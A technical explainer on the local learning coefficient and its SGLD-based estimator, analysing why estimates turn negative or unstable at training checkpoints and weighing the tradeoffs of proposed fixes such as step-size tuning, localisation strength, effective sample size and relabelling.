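# Negative and unstable estimates of the local learning coefficient

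## What the local learning coefficient is and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a positive number that describes the shape of a neural network's loss landscape around a minimum. The standard procedure for estimating it sometimes returns a negative number.

The discrepancy can be large. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and ran the procedure after every epoch (full pass through the training data). The average estimate was about −3,161 after the first epoch and became positive only between the eighth and ninth. This matters because researchers in developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training, plot LLC estimates over a training run and use the curves to divide the run into stages. Many points on these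 curves come from checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) taken while the network was still learning.

### Definition by volume

A network with d parameters is a point w in d-dimensional space, and the loss L(w) measures how badly the network predicts with those parameters. Training moves w towards a minimum of the loss, where there are usually directions along which the loss changes little or not at all. For example, in a network built from ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise), doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights applied to its output leaves the network's function unchanged. The existence of such directions is called degeneracy, and the LLC measures how much of it there is.

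Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the quantity by counting low-loss parameters. Take a local minimum w\* and a small ball around it that contains no point of lower loss. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds L(w\*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero the volume shrinks too, and it does so as a power of ε:

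V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. In some cases a power of −log ε multiplies the right-hand side, but this doesn't change λ. Halving a small tolerance ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying the parameters takes about λ more bits.

Two losses, each with two parameters, show how degeneracy affects λ. For w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross around them. Inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the area of the cross is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. Dividing a small ε by sixteen therefore shrinks the disc's area by fifteen sixteenths but the cross's area by only about half.

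In d dimensions, the disc generalises to an ellipsoid. Around an ordinary quadratic minimum, all the axes of this low-loss region scale as √ε, so λ = d/2 whatever the curvatures are. Degeneracy can only lower λ, and in neural networks it seems to lower it a great deal. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) reports an estimate of about 9.5 for a network with 20,601 parameters trained to solve a heat equation, whereas d/2 would be about 10,300.

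w\* must be a local minimum. If it lies on a slope, some points arbitrarily close to it have lower loss, and these all count as within tolerance however small ε becomes. The volume then levels off at a positive value, so there is no scaling law for λ to describe.

### The estimator

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of a million dimensions. Lau and colleagues go through a result from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that deals with degenerate models and that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. Let Lₙ be the average loss on a dataset of n examples. Add up exp(−nLₙ(w)) over all parameters near w\* and take minus the logarithm of the total. For large n the result, known as the local free energy, is approximately nLₙ(w\*) + λ log n. The LLC thus appears as a coefficient that one could solve for, if one could compute the sum. One cannot, but Watanabe had shown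 in 2013 that a certain average of nLₙ has the same two leading terms, and an average is something a sampler can approximate. Rearranging gives the estimator:

λ̂(w\*) = nβ [ E Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w\*) ], with β = 1/log n

In words: perturb the parameters around w\*, see how far the loss rises on average, and multiply by nβ. The perturbations do not come from an arbitrary cloud of noise. The expectation E runs over the local posterior, a probability distribution with density proportional to

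exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖² )

The first term in the exponent favours low loss. Its weight nβ, the effective sample size, is about 72,000 for a dataset of a million examples. The second term favours parameters close to w\*, and the localisation strength γ sets how strongly. This term replaces the ball in the definition, whose hard boundary would make sampling awkward.

A quadratic minimum shows why the formula works. If the loss has curvature hᵢ along direction i, the local posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ) in that direction, and the direction contributes ½ · nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ) to the estimate. When γ is much smaller than every nβhᵢ, each contribution is almost ½, and the d directions add up to about d/2, the correct value. A flat direction contributes nothing. Raising γ reduces the contribution of every curved direction, so the estimate depends on γ even though γ is not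 part of the definition of the LLC.

To draw from the local posterior, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. The sampler starts at w\* and repeatedly changes w by

Δw = (ε/2) [ −nβ ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w\* − w) ] + N(0, ε)

Here ε is the step size, although the literature also uses the letter for the loss tolerance, as above. The term −nβ ∇Lₘ(w) is a downhill step, with the gradient of the loss computed on a random minibatch of m examples instead of the whole dataset and scaled up by the effective sample size. The term γ(w\* − w) pulls the parameters back towards their starting point w\*, more strongly the further away they are. N(0, ε) is Gaussian noise with variance ε, drawn independently for each coordinate at every step. Without the noise, the sampler would be gradient descent with a pull towards w\*,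 and would settle at a point instead of exploring a region. The step size ε controls both the length of the downhill step and the size of the noise.

One run of this process is called a chain. The loss usually climbs at first, as the noise carries the parameters out of the minimum, and then flattens. Users discard the climbing part, called the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest. To save computation, they usually average the minibatch losses that the sampler already computed for its gradients.

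The procedure returns an LLC estimate from any starting parameter w\*, whether or not an LLC exists there. The estimate is negative when the average loss over the chain's samples is below the starting loss, Lₙ(w\*). Apart from minibatch noise, this can happen only if the chain reaches points with lower loss than w\*. Barajas-Solano writes that a negative estimate implies the chain visited a significant volume of parameter space with lower loss than its starting point, which was therefore not a true minimum. The formula multiplies the difference in loss by nβ, so with a million examples, an average loss only 0.001 below the start gives an estimate of about −72.

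Even at a true minimum, theory does not guarantee that the estimator finds the LLC. Replacing the ball with a soft pull changes the quantity being estimated, and Lau and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the new quantity equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ. There is also a gap in the theory for the sampler, SGLD. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out that its known convergence guarantees limit how fast the gradient may grow far from the origin. They prove that even simple networks with more than one layer of weights break that limit, so those guarantees don't cover them. Confidence in the estimator therefore has to come from experiments where the true LLC is already known.

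### Tests against known answers

Such cases are rare because calculating an exact LLC requires a resolution of singularities, a construction from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most models. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) mentions one obstacle, which is that the singularities of learning models are not isolated points. The most realistic networks with known values are deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, so the output is W_M ⋯ W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many different stacks multiply out to the same matrix, which makes the network's minima degenerate.

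In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks. It needs only the layer widths H₀, …, H_M (H₀ being the input dimension) and the rank r of the matrix to be learned. Write Δⱼ = Hⱼ − r for the spare width of layer j. The formula uses a subset of ℓ + 1 layers with the least spare width. If S is the sum of Δ over that subset, then S must be at least ℓ times the largest Δ inside it and less than ℓ times the smallest Δ outside it. With a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up,

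λ = ½[r(H₀ + H_M) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½ Σ ΔᵢΔⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of layers in the subset. The smallest interesting case can be checked by hand. Take two layers of width one that have to learn the zero function, so that the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂². All three widths are 1 and r = 0, which gives ℓ = 2, S = 3 and a = 1. The formula then yields 1/8 − 9/8 + 3/2 = 1/2, in agreement with the volume definition and half of what a quadratic minimum in two dimensions would have.

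Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, used this formula as ground truth. Earlier evidence that the estimator recovers true values came from toy models with two parameters. Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million, the largest with up to 40 layers and widths up to 3,000. To make the parameters more realistic, they gave each matrix, with probability one half, a randomly chosen rank. They then fed random inputs into each network and recorded its outputs as the dataset. The network's parameters therefore fit the dataset perfectly, so the chain was guaranteed to start at a global minimum. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range of sizes.

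In practice, researchers estimate the coefficient at parameters found by training, not at a constructed minimum. Furman and Lau therefore repeated the test from parameters they had trained for 50,000 steps with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual minibatch training method, and the estimates remained accurate.

These results required careful tuning. The step size had to fall from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest, with five times as many sampling steps to compensate, and the average used only the last tenth of each chain. Even so, the parameters in some chains grew too large for the computer to represent, so instability is not limited to checkpoints from the middle of training. Furman and Lau tuned the settings once per size class rather than for each network, and they note that local geometry varies considerably between networks of similar size.

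The ground truth is also imperfect, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the global minima of a network, whereas the chains started from one minimum chosen at random. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but did not know that they were. Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this uncertainty by constructing minima whose own LLC they could calculate, again in networks of up to 100 million parameters. In networks small enough to compare different kinds of minima, plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones, where larger steps mostly produced more numerical failures. In the larger networks, they tested only the most degenerate minima, and a significant fraction of the estimates diverged at the step sizes that brought SGLD's average error close to zero. A variant of SGLD that adapts the step to each parameter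 (RMSProp preconditioning) was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Because Aoyagi's formula gives only a lower bound on the LLC at the chosen minimum, the earlier comparison could easily have missed such underestimates, so the agreement it found probably shows only that the estimates have the right scale and roughly track differences between networks.

Furman and Lau separately tested the effect of minibatches by comparing SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm on a small ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units. The latter is an older sampler that computes every gradient on the full dataset and rejects some proposed steps to correct for numerical error. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD needed far less computation on the large ones. This is good evidence that minibatch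 noise does little harm in a network of this size. It doesn't show that either estimate was right, because no one knows the true LLC of that network. Here too, the chains started from a minimum by construction.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to ordinary networks. Furman and Lau say that accuracy in linear networks does not establish accuracy in nonlinear ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland add that deep linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their learning coefficients are always multiples of 1/2, so a minimum like that of w₁²w₂⁴, with its LLC of 1/4, never occurs in them. Also, every comparison with a known value started from a minimum or from a point that training had brought close to one. Furman and Lau followed the estimate through training in one further experiment, but they replaced the training labels with the network's current outputs, which makes each checkpoint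 a minimum of a different loss.

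## Why estimates turn negative or unstable

An LLC estimate can go wrong for four reasons. The starting parameter may lie on a slope or at a saddle, where no LLC exists. The chain may start at a true minimum and escape to a region of lower loss. The steps may be too large for the local curvature, so that the chain overshoots and, in the worst case, diverges, or the chain may be too short to settle. A bad starting point or an escape can make the estimate negative. Oversized steps and short chains mostly change its size, which can hide a negative value.

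In the troubleshooting notes of the 2024 version of their paper, Lau and colleagues warn that an estimate can be negative when w\* is not near a local minimum. They add that it can be negative even at a local minimum, if the chain moves to an area with lower loss than its start.

### Starting on a slope

On a slope, V(ε) approaches a positive value instead of zero as ε goes to zero, so the LLC is undefined. For the linear loss L(w) = w₁, that value is half the volume of the ball, however small the ball is.

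The estimator returns a number anyway, and a quadratic model of the loss shows which one. Suppose that moving a distance xᵢ from w\* in direction i changes the loss by gᵢxᵢ + ½hᵢxᵢ², where gᵢ is the gradient and hᵢ the curvature. Write Gᵢ = nβgᵢ and Hᵢ = nβhᵢ. The local posterior is still Gaussian with variance 1/(Hᵢ + γ), as at a minimum, but its centre now lies downhill from w\*, at −Gᵢ/(Hᵢ + γ). Averaging the change in loss over this Gaussian and multiplying by nβ gives

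λ̂ = Σ [ Hᵢ/(2(Hᵢ + γ)) − Gᵢ²(Hᵢ + 2γ)/(2(Hᵢ + γ)²) ]

Cai derives an equivalent formula in matrix form. The curvature term is the same as at a quadratic minimum and never exceeds ½ per direction. The slope term grows with the square of the gradient and has no such limit. At γ = 0, the sum simplifies to d/2, which is the LLC of the minimum below w\* that the network has not reached, minus nβ times the excess loss of w\* over that minimum.

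In an invented example, the loss at some point has H = 100 and no gradient in 20 directions, and H = 1 and G = 10 in one shallow direction. The minimum below that point has an LLC of 21/2 = 10.5.

| γ | Curvature terms | Slope term | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | −50 | −39.5 |
| 1 | 10.2 | −37.5 | −27.3 |
| 10 | 9.1 | −8.7 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1000 | 0.91 | −0.10 | 0.81 |

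The loss and the starting point are the same in every row. A stronger pull makes the estimate positive, but it also suppresses the curvature terms. The estimate peaks at about 4.8, at γ ≈ 45, well short of 10.5. The effective sample size, nβ, matters just as much. With γ = 10, multiplying nβ by ten changes the estimate from 0.46 to about −365. At a true quadratic minimum, a larger nβ would bring the estimate closer to the LLC.

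If the loss has no curvature, the formula reduces to −ΣGᵢ²/γ, a case Cai also works out. The estimate then depends only on the size of the gradient and the two sampler settings, nβ and γ.

Cai's digit-recognition networks show this effect. At initialisation, the average estimate was −15,513. The effective sample size in that experiment was 10,000, so the average loss along the chains was about 1.55 below the starting loss of 2.30. The sampler had in effect trained the networks to a loss averaging about 0.75, slightly better than the 0.79 they reached after a full epoch of ordinary training.

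*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists this as a pitfall of choosing sampler settings for agents whose loss is regret (the shortfall from the best possible performance). According to the paper, it occurs when localisation is weak, nβ is high and the step size is small. The first two conditions are consistent with the formula.

A positive estimate doesn't prove that training has reached a minimum. In Cai's experiment, the average estimate turned positive at the ninth epoch, when the training loss was about 0.24, and the loss later fell to 0.016. The estimate probably turned positive because the slope had become gentle enough for the curvature terms to outweigh it.

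A better sampler would not remove the problem, because the formula already assumes perfect sampling. Barajas-Solano used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a more elaborate method than SGLD, and still cautions that estimates from early in training can be small or negative because the parameters are not yet at a minimum. Barajas-Solano also divided the loss by 2σ², where σ is the assumed noise in the data, so lowering σ from 1 to 0.01 has the same effect on the loss term as multiplying nβ by 10,000. Barajas-Solano found that σ = 0.01 often gave negative estimates and rejected it.

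When there is little curvature, the slope term can dominate even if the slope is tiny. This may explain a result in *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), which restricted the sampler to parts of a small trained network. The estimate was 147 ± 2 for one whole block of the network, but for a single dead unit (one that no longer affects the output) it stayed below zero at every setting tried. The curvature terms of such a unit are close to zero, so a slight leftover gradient would be enough to make the total negative.

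### Starting at a saddle

At a saddle the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in at least one direction. For the loss w₁² − w₂², exactly half of any disc centered on the origin lies below the starting loss, so the volume does not shrink to zero. The same happens on a slope.

In the quadratic model, a direction with H = −κ contributes

−κ/(2(γ − κ))

to the estimate, provided γ is larger than κ. At γ = 2κ the contribution is −½, enough to cancel one ordinary direction. At γ = 1.1κ it is −5 and at γ = 1.01κ it is −50, so it falls without limit as γ approaches κ from above. A small change in localisation strength can therefore change the estimate by any amount. When γ is κ or less, the pull is too weak to hold the chain, and the model has no stationary distribution. In a real network the chain would slide away until the loss curved upwards again, and the estimate would depend on where that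 happened and on how long the chain ran.

Saddles are hard to distinguish from minima, because the gradient can be small and the training loss can plateau near either. The deep linear networks that Furman and Lau followed through training passed near a sequence of saddles, each corresponding to a matrix of higher rank than the one before.

### Escape from a true minimum

The LLC is defined on a ball around w\*, whereas the local posterior only penalizes distance from w\*. If the loss is lower by Δ at a point at distance r from w\*, the local posterior's density there is exp(nβΔ − γr²/2) times its density at w\*. With a million examples and γ = 1, a point with a loss only 0.001 lower has a higher density than w\* at any distance up to 12. The local posterior may therefore put much of its mass in the lower-loss region, and a chain that samples it accurately will end up there. Running the chain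 longer makes this failure more likely.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) provides the best-documented case. It studies a network trained to reconstruct six input features after compressing them into two hidden dimensions. The network's weights assign each feature an arrow in the plane. At many critical points of the loss (where the gradient is zero), the arrows form a regular polygon. The 5-gon, for example, represents five features and leaves out the sixth.

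Chen and colleagues estimated the LLC along 400 training runs with the same sampler settings throughout (a step size of 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 steps). The estimates were negative at the most degenerate critical points. The sampler computed its gradients on the full dataset, so minibatch noise was not the cause. Chen and colleagues explain that some chains left the region around their starting point and entered another phase, the neighbourhood of a different critical point with lower loss. They attribute this to a badly chosen step size. They kept the settings uniform because they could not predict which critical point a run would visit.

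Their formulas for the loss show how easily a chain can escape. At the 5-gon, the bias of the ignored feature can take any negative value without changing the loss, which is one of the degeneracies that lower the LLC. But the loss falls from 0.0687 to 0.0618 as the bias rises from zero to 1/12. A chain can drift along the flat direction and into the lower region without climbing a barrier, and ordinary training does the same. Degenerate minima have more such routes, which is probably part of why the negative values appeared where the true LLC should be lowest.

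Some of the negative estimates may not come from chains escaping a minimum. Chen and colleagues prove that the various 4-gons are critical points but not that they are minima, so some chains may have started at saddles.

For a second set of estimates, they ran ten chains of 10,000 steps from each critical point, with γ = 0.1, and discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point. They tuned the step size by hand so that most chains were kept. The table shows some of the results. A corner is "off" when a large negative bias suppresses the feature it represents.

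| Critical point | Theoretical LLC | Estimate (standard deviation) | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon, four corners off | unknown | 0.000 (0.00) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4-gon, three corners off | unknown | 1.024 (0.74) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4-gon, two corners off | unknown | 1.689 (0.88) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4-gon, one corner off | unknown | 2.991 (0.35) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4-gon | unknown | 5.297 (0.04) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5-gon | 7 | 7.705 (0.85) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
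| 5-gon, sixth bias positive | 8.5 | 9.906 (1.27) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 9.027 (0.59) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The negative values are gone, and the estimates that can be checked against theory are 6% to 17% too high. But the required step size varies by a factor of 100 within one network of 18 parameters, and the uniform step size of 0.001 was 20 to 2,000 times larger than the tuned values. The discarding rule also removes the chains most likely to give negative values, so the table shows how the estimator behaves when no chain escapes, but not how often chains escape.

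Lau and colleagues had the same problem with ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They calibrated the sampler once for each set of experiments and used those settings at every checkpoint of every run. Some estimates were negative and some chains diverged, so they removed these by hand. They report that these cases were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars.

### Steps that are too large

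The quadratic model also explains divergence. Let A = H + γ be the total curvature in some direction, counting the pull towards w\*. At a minimum, one SGLD step multiplies the displacement by 1 − εA/2 (ε now being the step size) and adds noise of variance ε. Once the chain has settled, its variance V no longer changes from step to step:

V = (1 − εA/2)² V + ε, and therefore V = (1/A) · 1/(1 − εA/4)

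The exact local posterior has variance 1/A, so the finite step inflates both the variance and that direction's contribution to the estimate by a factor of 1/(1 − εA/4). The contribution is 11% too high at εA = 0.4, twice the right value at εA = 2, and four times the right value at εA = 3. Once ε exceeds 4/A, each step lands farther from the minimum, on the other side, than where it started, and the chain diverges. Cai checked the inflation on the one-parameter loss w², whose LLC is ½. The formula predicts estimates of 0.526 and 0.556 for the two step sizes tested, and the measured averages were 0.528 and 0.555.

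Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting and say that too large a value causes overestimates or numerical failure. The largest usable step size depends only on the steepest direction of the loss, so a step size that works at one checkpoint can fail at another where a single direction has become steeper.

Inflation can also hide a slope. In the invented example above, with γ = 1, the correct average gives an estimate of −27.3. A step size of about 0.029, still below the limit of 0.040, would inflate the contributions of the 20 steep directions almost fourfold and raise the estimate to roughly zero. A somewhat larger step would make it positive.

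Outside the quadratic model, a chain that overshoots may land in a flatter region, where the same step size is stable, and continue from there instead of diverging. This is probably how a badly chosen step size led to the escapes that Chen and colleagues saw. It would also explain why Hitchcock and Hoogland, who estimated LLCs for individual attention heads of a transformer at several checkpoints, caution that standard SGLD with too large a step might return plausible but inaccurate values without any obvious sign of trouble. DevInterp's *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, the page for a Python package that computes these estimates, gives a more general warning: "All sampling is sensitive to hyperparameters."

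### Chains that are too short

A smaller step avoids overshooting but slows the chain down. A direction with total curvature A needs roughly 2/(εA) steps to settle. Since the steepest direction, with curvature A_max, limits ε to less than 4/A_max, a direction 10,000 times shallower needs at least 5,000 steps. Until a direction settles, it contributes too little, so an estimate at a true minimum comes out too low. Lau and colleagues advise waiting until the loss along the chain is flat, because even a slow upward drift can mean a significant underestimate.

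In the extreme case, the chain hardly moves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that a very small step size may freeze the sampler and give an estimate near zero. A highly degenerate minimum also gives an estimate near zero. The 0.000 in the table above could have either cause if judged by the number alone, because at a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ the noise of 10,000 steps moves each parameter by only about 0.07. The value is probably right, though, because Chen and colleagues prove that in a four-feature version of the model the loss is exactly constant around this point.

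The same paper on grokking (delayed generalisation during training) estimated the LLC of one trained model repeatedly, changing only the sampler settings. The estimate was log-linearly related to γ at each of several step sizes. The quadratic formula can produce this pattern even with perfect sampling if the curvatures at the minimum are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, because each tenfold increase in γ then suppresses about the same number of directions. An estimate can therefore be stable from chain to chain and still depend on γ.

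A short chain that starts away from a minimum can give an estimate that is too high. Cai ran chains on the loss w₁²w₂² from a point slightly off the minimum, and measured their average loss relative to the known lowest loss instead of the starting loss. The correct value under those conditions is about 0.43. The best step size gave 0.40 and the smallest gave 3.3, presumably because the chains with the smallest steps had not finished descending.

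When the reference is the starting loss, as is usual, the sign of the estimate can depend on the length of the chain. In the invented example, with γ = 1 and a modest step size of 0.004, the 20 steep directions settle within about ten steps, and the average loss rises until the estimate is about 9. The chain takes hundreds of steps to move downhill along the shallow direction. As it does, the estimate falls below zero after about 70 steps and levels off near −26. A chain stopped at step 50 would give a positive estimate that looked normal.

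## What the proposed fixes do and what they cost

Most of the proposed fixes adjust the sampler's settings, but Furman and Lau changed the loss that the sampler explores, and Hitchcock and Hoogland compared SGLD with other samplers.

### Step size and chain length

For choosing the step size, Furman and Lau and Lau and colleagues recommend a diagnostic borrowed from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. That sampler proposes a step from X to X′ and accepts it with probability

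min( 1, π(X′) q(X | X′) / [π(X) q(X′ | X)] )

where π is the density of the local posterior and q(X′ | X) is the density with which the sampler proposes X′ from X. SGLD never rejects a step, but one can still calculate the probability, and a low average is a sign of large numerical errors. Both papers advise aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95, and calculating it at only one step in twenty to save time.

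Both papers also appear to reverse the instructions for using it: "Below this range, increase step size to avoid numerical error." A low acceptance probability means that the steps are too large, as the papers explain a few lines earlier, so the right response is a smaller step. Above the range, a larger step saves computation. The printed formula for q assumes a drift of ε∇log π and noise of variance 2ε, whereas the SGLD update uses half of each, so users have to halve SGLD's ε before putting it into the formula.

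In the quadratic model, the accuracy that the acceptance target gives depends on the number of steep directions. With exact gradients and 20 equally steep directions, an average acceptance of 0.9 corresponds to εA ≈ 0.4, where the estimate is about 11% too high. With a million such directions, their small errors add up in the acceptance ratio, so 0.9 corresponds to εA ≈ 0.011 and an error of 0.3%. The target is therefore strict for large networks, but meeting it requires long chains. At εA ≈ 0.011, a direction 10,000 times shallower than the steepest one needs almost two million steps to settle.

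The diagnostic detects oversized steps but not a bad starting point. On a constant slope the ratio is exactly 1 for any step size, so a chain that moves steadily downhill gets a perfect score.

Running a chain until its loss is flat corrects the underestimates that short chains produce. Furman and Lau write that too many steps never reduce accuracy, but this holds only if the chain cannot leave its minimum. In their troubleshooting notes, Lau and colleagues suggest shortening the chain as one remedy when it wanders into lower loss, though it may then explore too little. Overall, they recommend gradually lowering the step size in such cases while lengthening the chain. This fixes overshooting but does much less to stop a chain from drifting away along a flat direction, because the distance that noise carries it depends on the step size multiplied by the number of steps, and that product stays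 roughly the same.

### Localisation strength

A larger γ makes escape less likely and limits how far a chain can descend a slope. Lau and colleagues warn that too large a value overwhelms the gradient of the loss, so the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. They recommend values between 1 and 10.

Whether γ has any effect depends on the other settings. In a flat direction, its pull needs about 2/(εγ) steps to take effect, and many chains are much shorter than that. The table compares four experiments from these two papers with one from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One predicted text, and the other, which appears in the table, learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input.

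| Experiment | Step size | γ | Steps in the chain | Steps the pull needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, 100 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 50,000 | 100 million |
| ResNet18, varying the learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 3,000 | 10 million |
| Deep linear networks during training | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 100 | 2 million |
| ReLU network on handwritten digits | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Regression transformer | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 67 | 5,000 | 100 |

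In the first three rows, small steps and short chains keep the sampler local, and γ has almost no influence. Over the whole ResNet18 chain, the noise moves each parameter by only about 0.02, and raising γ from 1 to 10 would change almost nothing. On a gentle slope, a chain of T steps that stops this early descends about as far as a fully settled chain with γ = 2/(εT), which is about 3,300 for ResNet18. Doubling the number of steps would then roughly double the slope's negative contribution. Readers can therefore infer little from a published γ about how local a sampler was unless the paper also reports the step size and chain length.

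In the regression transformer, by contrast, the pull takes effect well before the chain ends. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not minima, but report stable estimates throughout training when localisation is strong enough. According to the quadratic formula, localisation this strong also shrinks the contributions of directions with positive curvature. Their settings imply that γ and nβ are both about 67, so a direction with curvature h contributes ½ · h/(h + 1) instead of nearly ½. That is 0.25 for a curvature of 1 and 0.045 for a curvature of 0.1.

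If γ is far larger than every nβhᵢ, the total approaches nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures (the trace of the Hessian matrix). The estimate then measures how sharply the loss curves, which by definition does not affect the LLC. This did not happen with the regression transformer, since Hoogland and colleagues found a period of training in which the LLC estimate rose while the curvature fell.

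### Effective sample size and calibration

The same paper includes a guide to choosing the settings. Its largest change from earlier practice is to replace nβ = n/log n with nβ = m/log m, where m is the number of examples in a minibatch. For the regression transformer, with a dataset of 2²⁰ examples and minibatches of 1,024, this reduces nβ from about 75,600 to 148, a factor of 512. The values actually used were about half of 148.

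The motive for the rule was numerical. A larger dataset raises nβ and forces a smaller step, and the gradient term then starts to outweigh the injected noise, which requires larger minibatches and longer chains to offset. But the rule also makes negative estimates much smaller in magnitude. On a slope without curvature, the estimate is proportional to the square of nβ, so the rule shrinks it by a factor of about 262,000 if γ stays the same.

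Lowering nβ reduces the resolution of the estimate. An estimate of 50 at nβ = 148 means that the average loss along the chain was 0.34 above the starting loss. At the default nβ, the same estimate would correspond to a rise of 0.0007. The LLC concerns vanishingly small loss tolerances, so an estimate from a chain with such a large rise may reflect a much coarser feature of the landscape. Watanabe's result also does not cover this choice, because it requires β to shrink in proportion to 1/log n as n grows.

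For the remaining choices, Hoogland and colleagues run a grid sweep over step size, inverse temperature and localisation strength at the end of training, and apply three rules:

- The step size should be large enough for the estimate to converge within the chain, but not so large that chains diverge.
- γ should be as small as possible without letting chains escape to better optima.
- β should be as large as possible, up to 1/log n.

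They then recheck the chosen settings at some earlier checkpoints, because settings that behave well at the end of training can produce divergent chains earlier. This helps find instability but is less useful for choosing γ, because the rule about escape assumes that the chain starts at an optimum. In the middle of training, there are usually points with lower loss nearby, and a chain that moves to them is sampling correctly. If someone raises γ until the estimates look stable, that choice partly determines the estimates, so a positive curve is weak evidence that the checkpoints were close to minima.

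The guide recommends plotting a running estimate to spot failures, calculated after each step from the average loss so far. A curve that explodes indicates the gradient term is too large, and one that is still climbing at the end indicates the step size is too small. A curve that rises and then falls indicates an escape, although descent from a starting point on a slope produces the same shape. The running average also reacts late. In the earlier example of a short chain, the running estimate would turn negative only after about 140 steps, twice as many as the loss takes to drop below its starting value. Plotting the loss as well would show the descent sooner.

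The guide also suggests resetting the random seed before each checkpoint, so that every chain receives the same sequence of noise and minibatches. Hoogland and colleagues found that this smooths the LLC curve without changing its overall shape, and that the difference is barely visible except late in training. Shared noise makes neighbouring checkpoints easier to compare because part of the random error cancels. It can't remove errors common to all the chains, such as those from a short chain or a strong pull, so a smooth curve can still be inaccurate. Hoogland and colleagues also found that changing the minibatch size had a negligible effect, and that changing the dataset size had little effect above some threshold.

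Why estimates away from minima are stable at all is, in their words, "an interesting open problem". They speculate that the procedure may in effect return the LLC of a different loss that has a critical point at the current parameter.

### Relabelling the data

To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint w_t, Furman and Lau constructed a loss with a global minimum at w_t. They kept the training inputs but replaced each label with the network's output at w_t. With squared error, the loss at w_t is then zero and no other parameter can have a lower one, so the estimate cannot be negative, whatever the sampler does. The same would hold for cross-entropy if the new labels were the network's full output probabilities.

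Furman and Lau used the method to follow deep linear networks past the series of saddles mentioned earlier, a pattern known as saddle-to-saddle training. The networks had five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers of equal width, and were trained to learn the diagonal matrix with entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 from 10,000 random inputs. With very small initial weights, the loss falls in steps, and they found that the LLC estimate rose in matching steps. They note that the estimate isn't needed to find the transitions in this case, because the training loss already shows them.

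The price is that the sampler explores a different landscape. For an input x with true label y, the change in training loss between w_t and a nearby w splits into two parts:

‖f(w) − y‖² − ‖f(w_t) − y‖² = ‖f(w) − f(w_t)‖² + 2 (f(w) − f(w_t)) · (f(w_t) − y)

Here f(w) is the network's output for x. Relabelling keeps the first term on the right and deletes the second, which contains the entire slope and everything else that could make the estimate negative. The second term is zero once the network fits its data perfectly, so relabelling then makes no difference. Before that, the relabelled estimate measures how many nearby parameters compute nearly the same function as the checkpoint. It doesn't depend on the true labels, so the same parameters would get the same value on two different tasks.

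A network that computes w₁w₂x and is trained to learn the function x shows the difference. Its training loss is proportional to (w₁w₂ − 1)², which has a saddle at the origin, so the LLC is undefined there. After relabelling at the origin, the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², which has an LLC of ½ there.

Relabelling gives each checkpoint a well-defined LLC, but the rising steps in the experiment probably weren't changes in that LLC. A network with five inputs and five outputs computes a matrix with 25 entries. If its hidden layers have at least five units and its weight matrices have full rank, which a random start makes almost certain, small changes in the weights can produce any small change in those entries. The relabelled loss then curves upwards in exactly 25 directions and is flat in all the others, so its LLC is 12.5 at every checkpoint.

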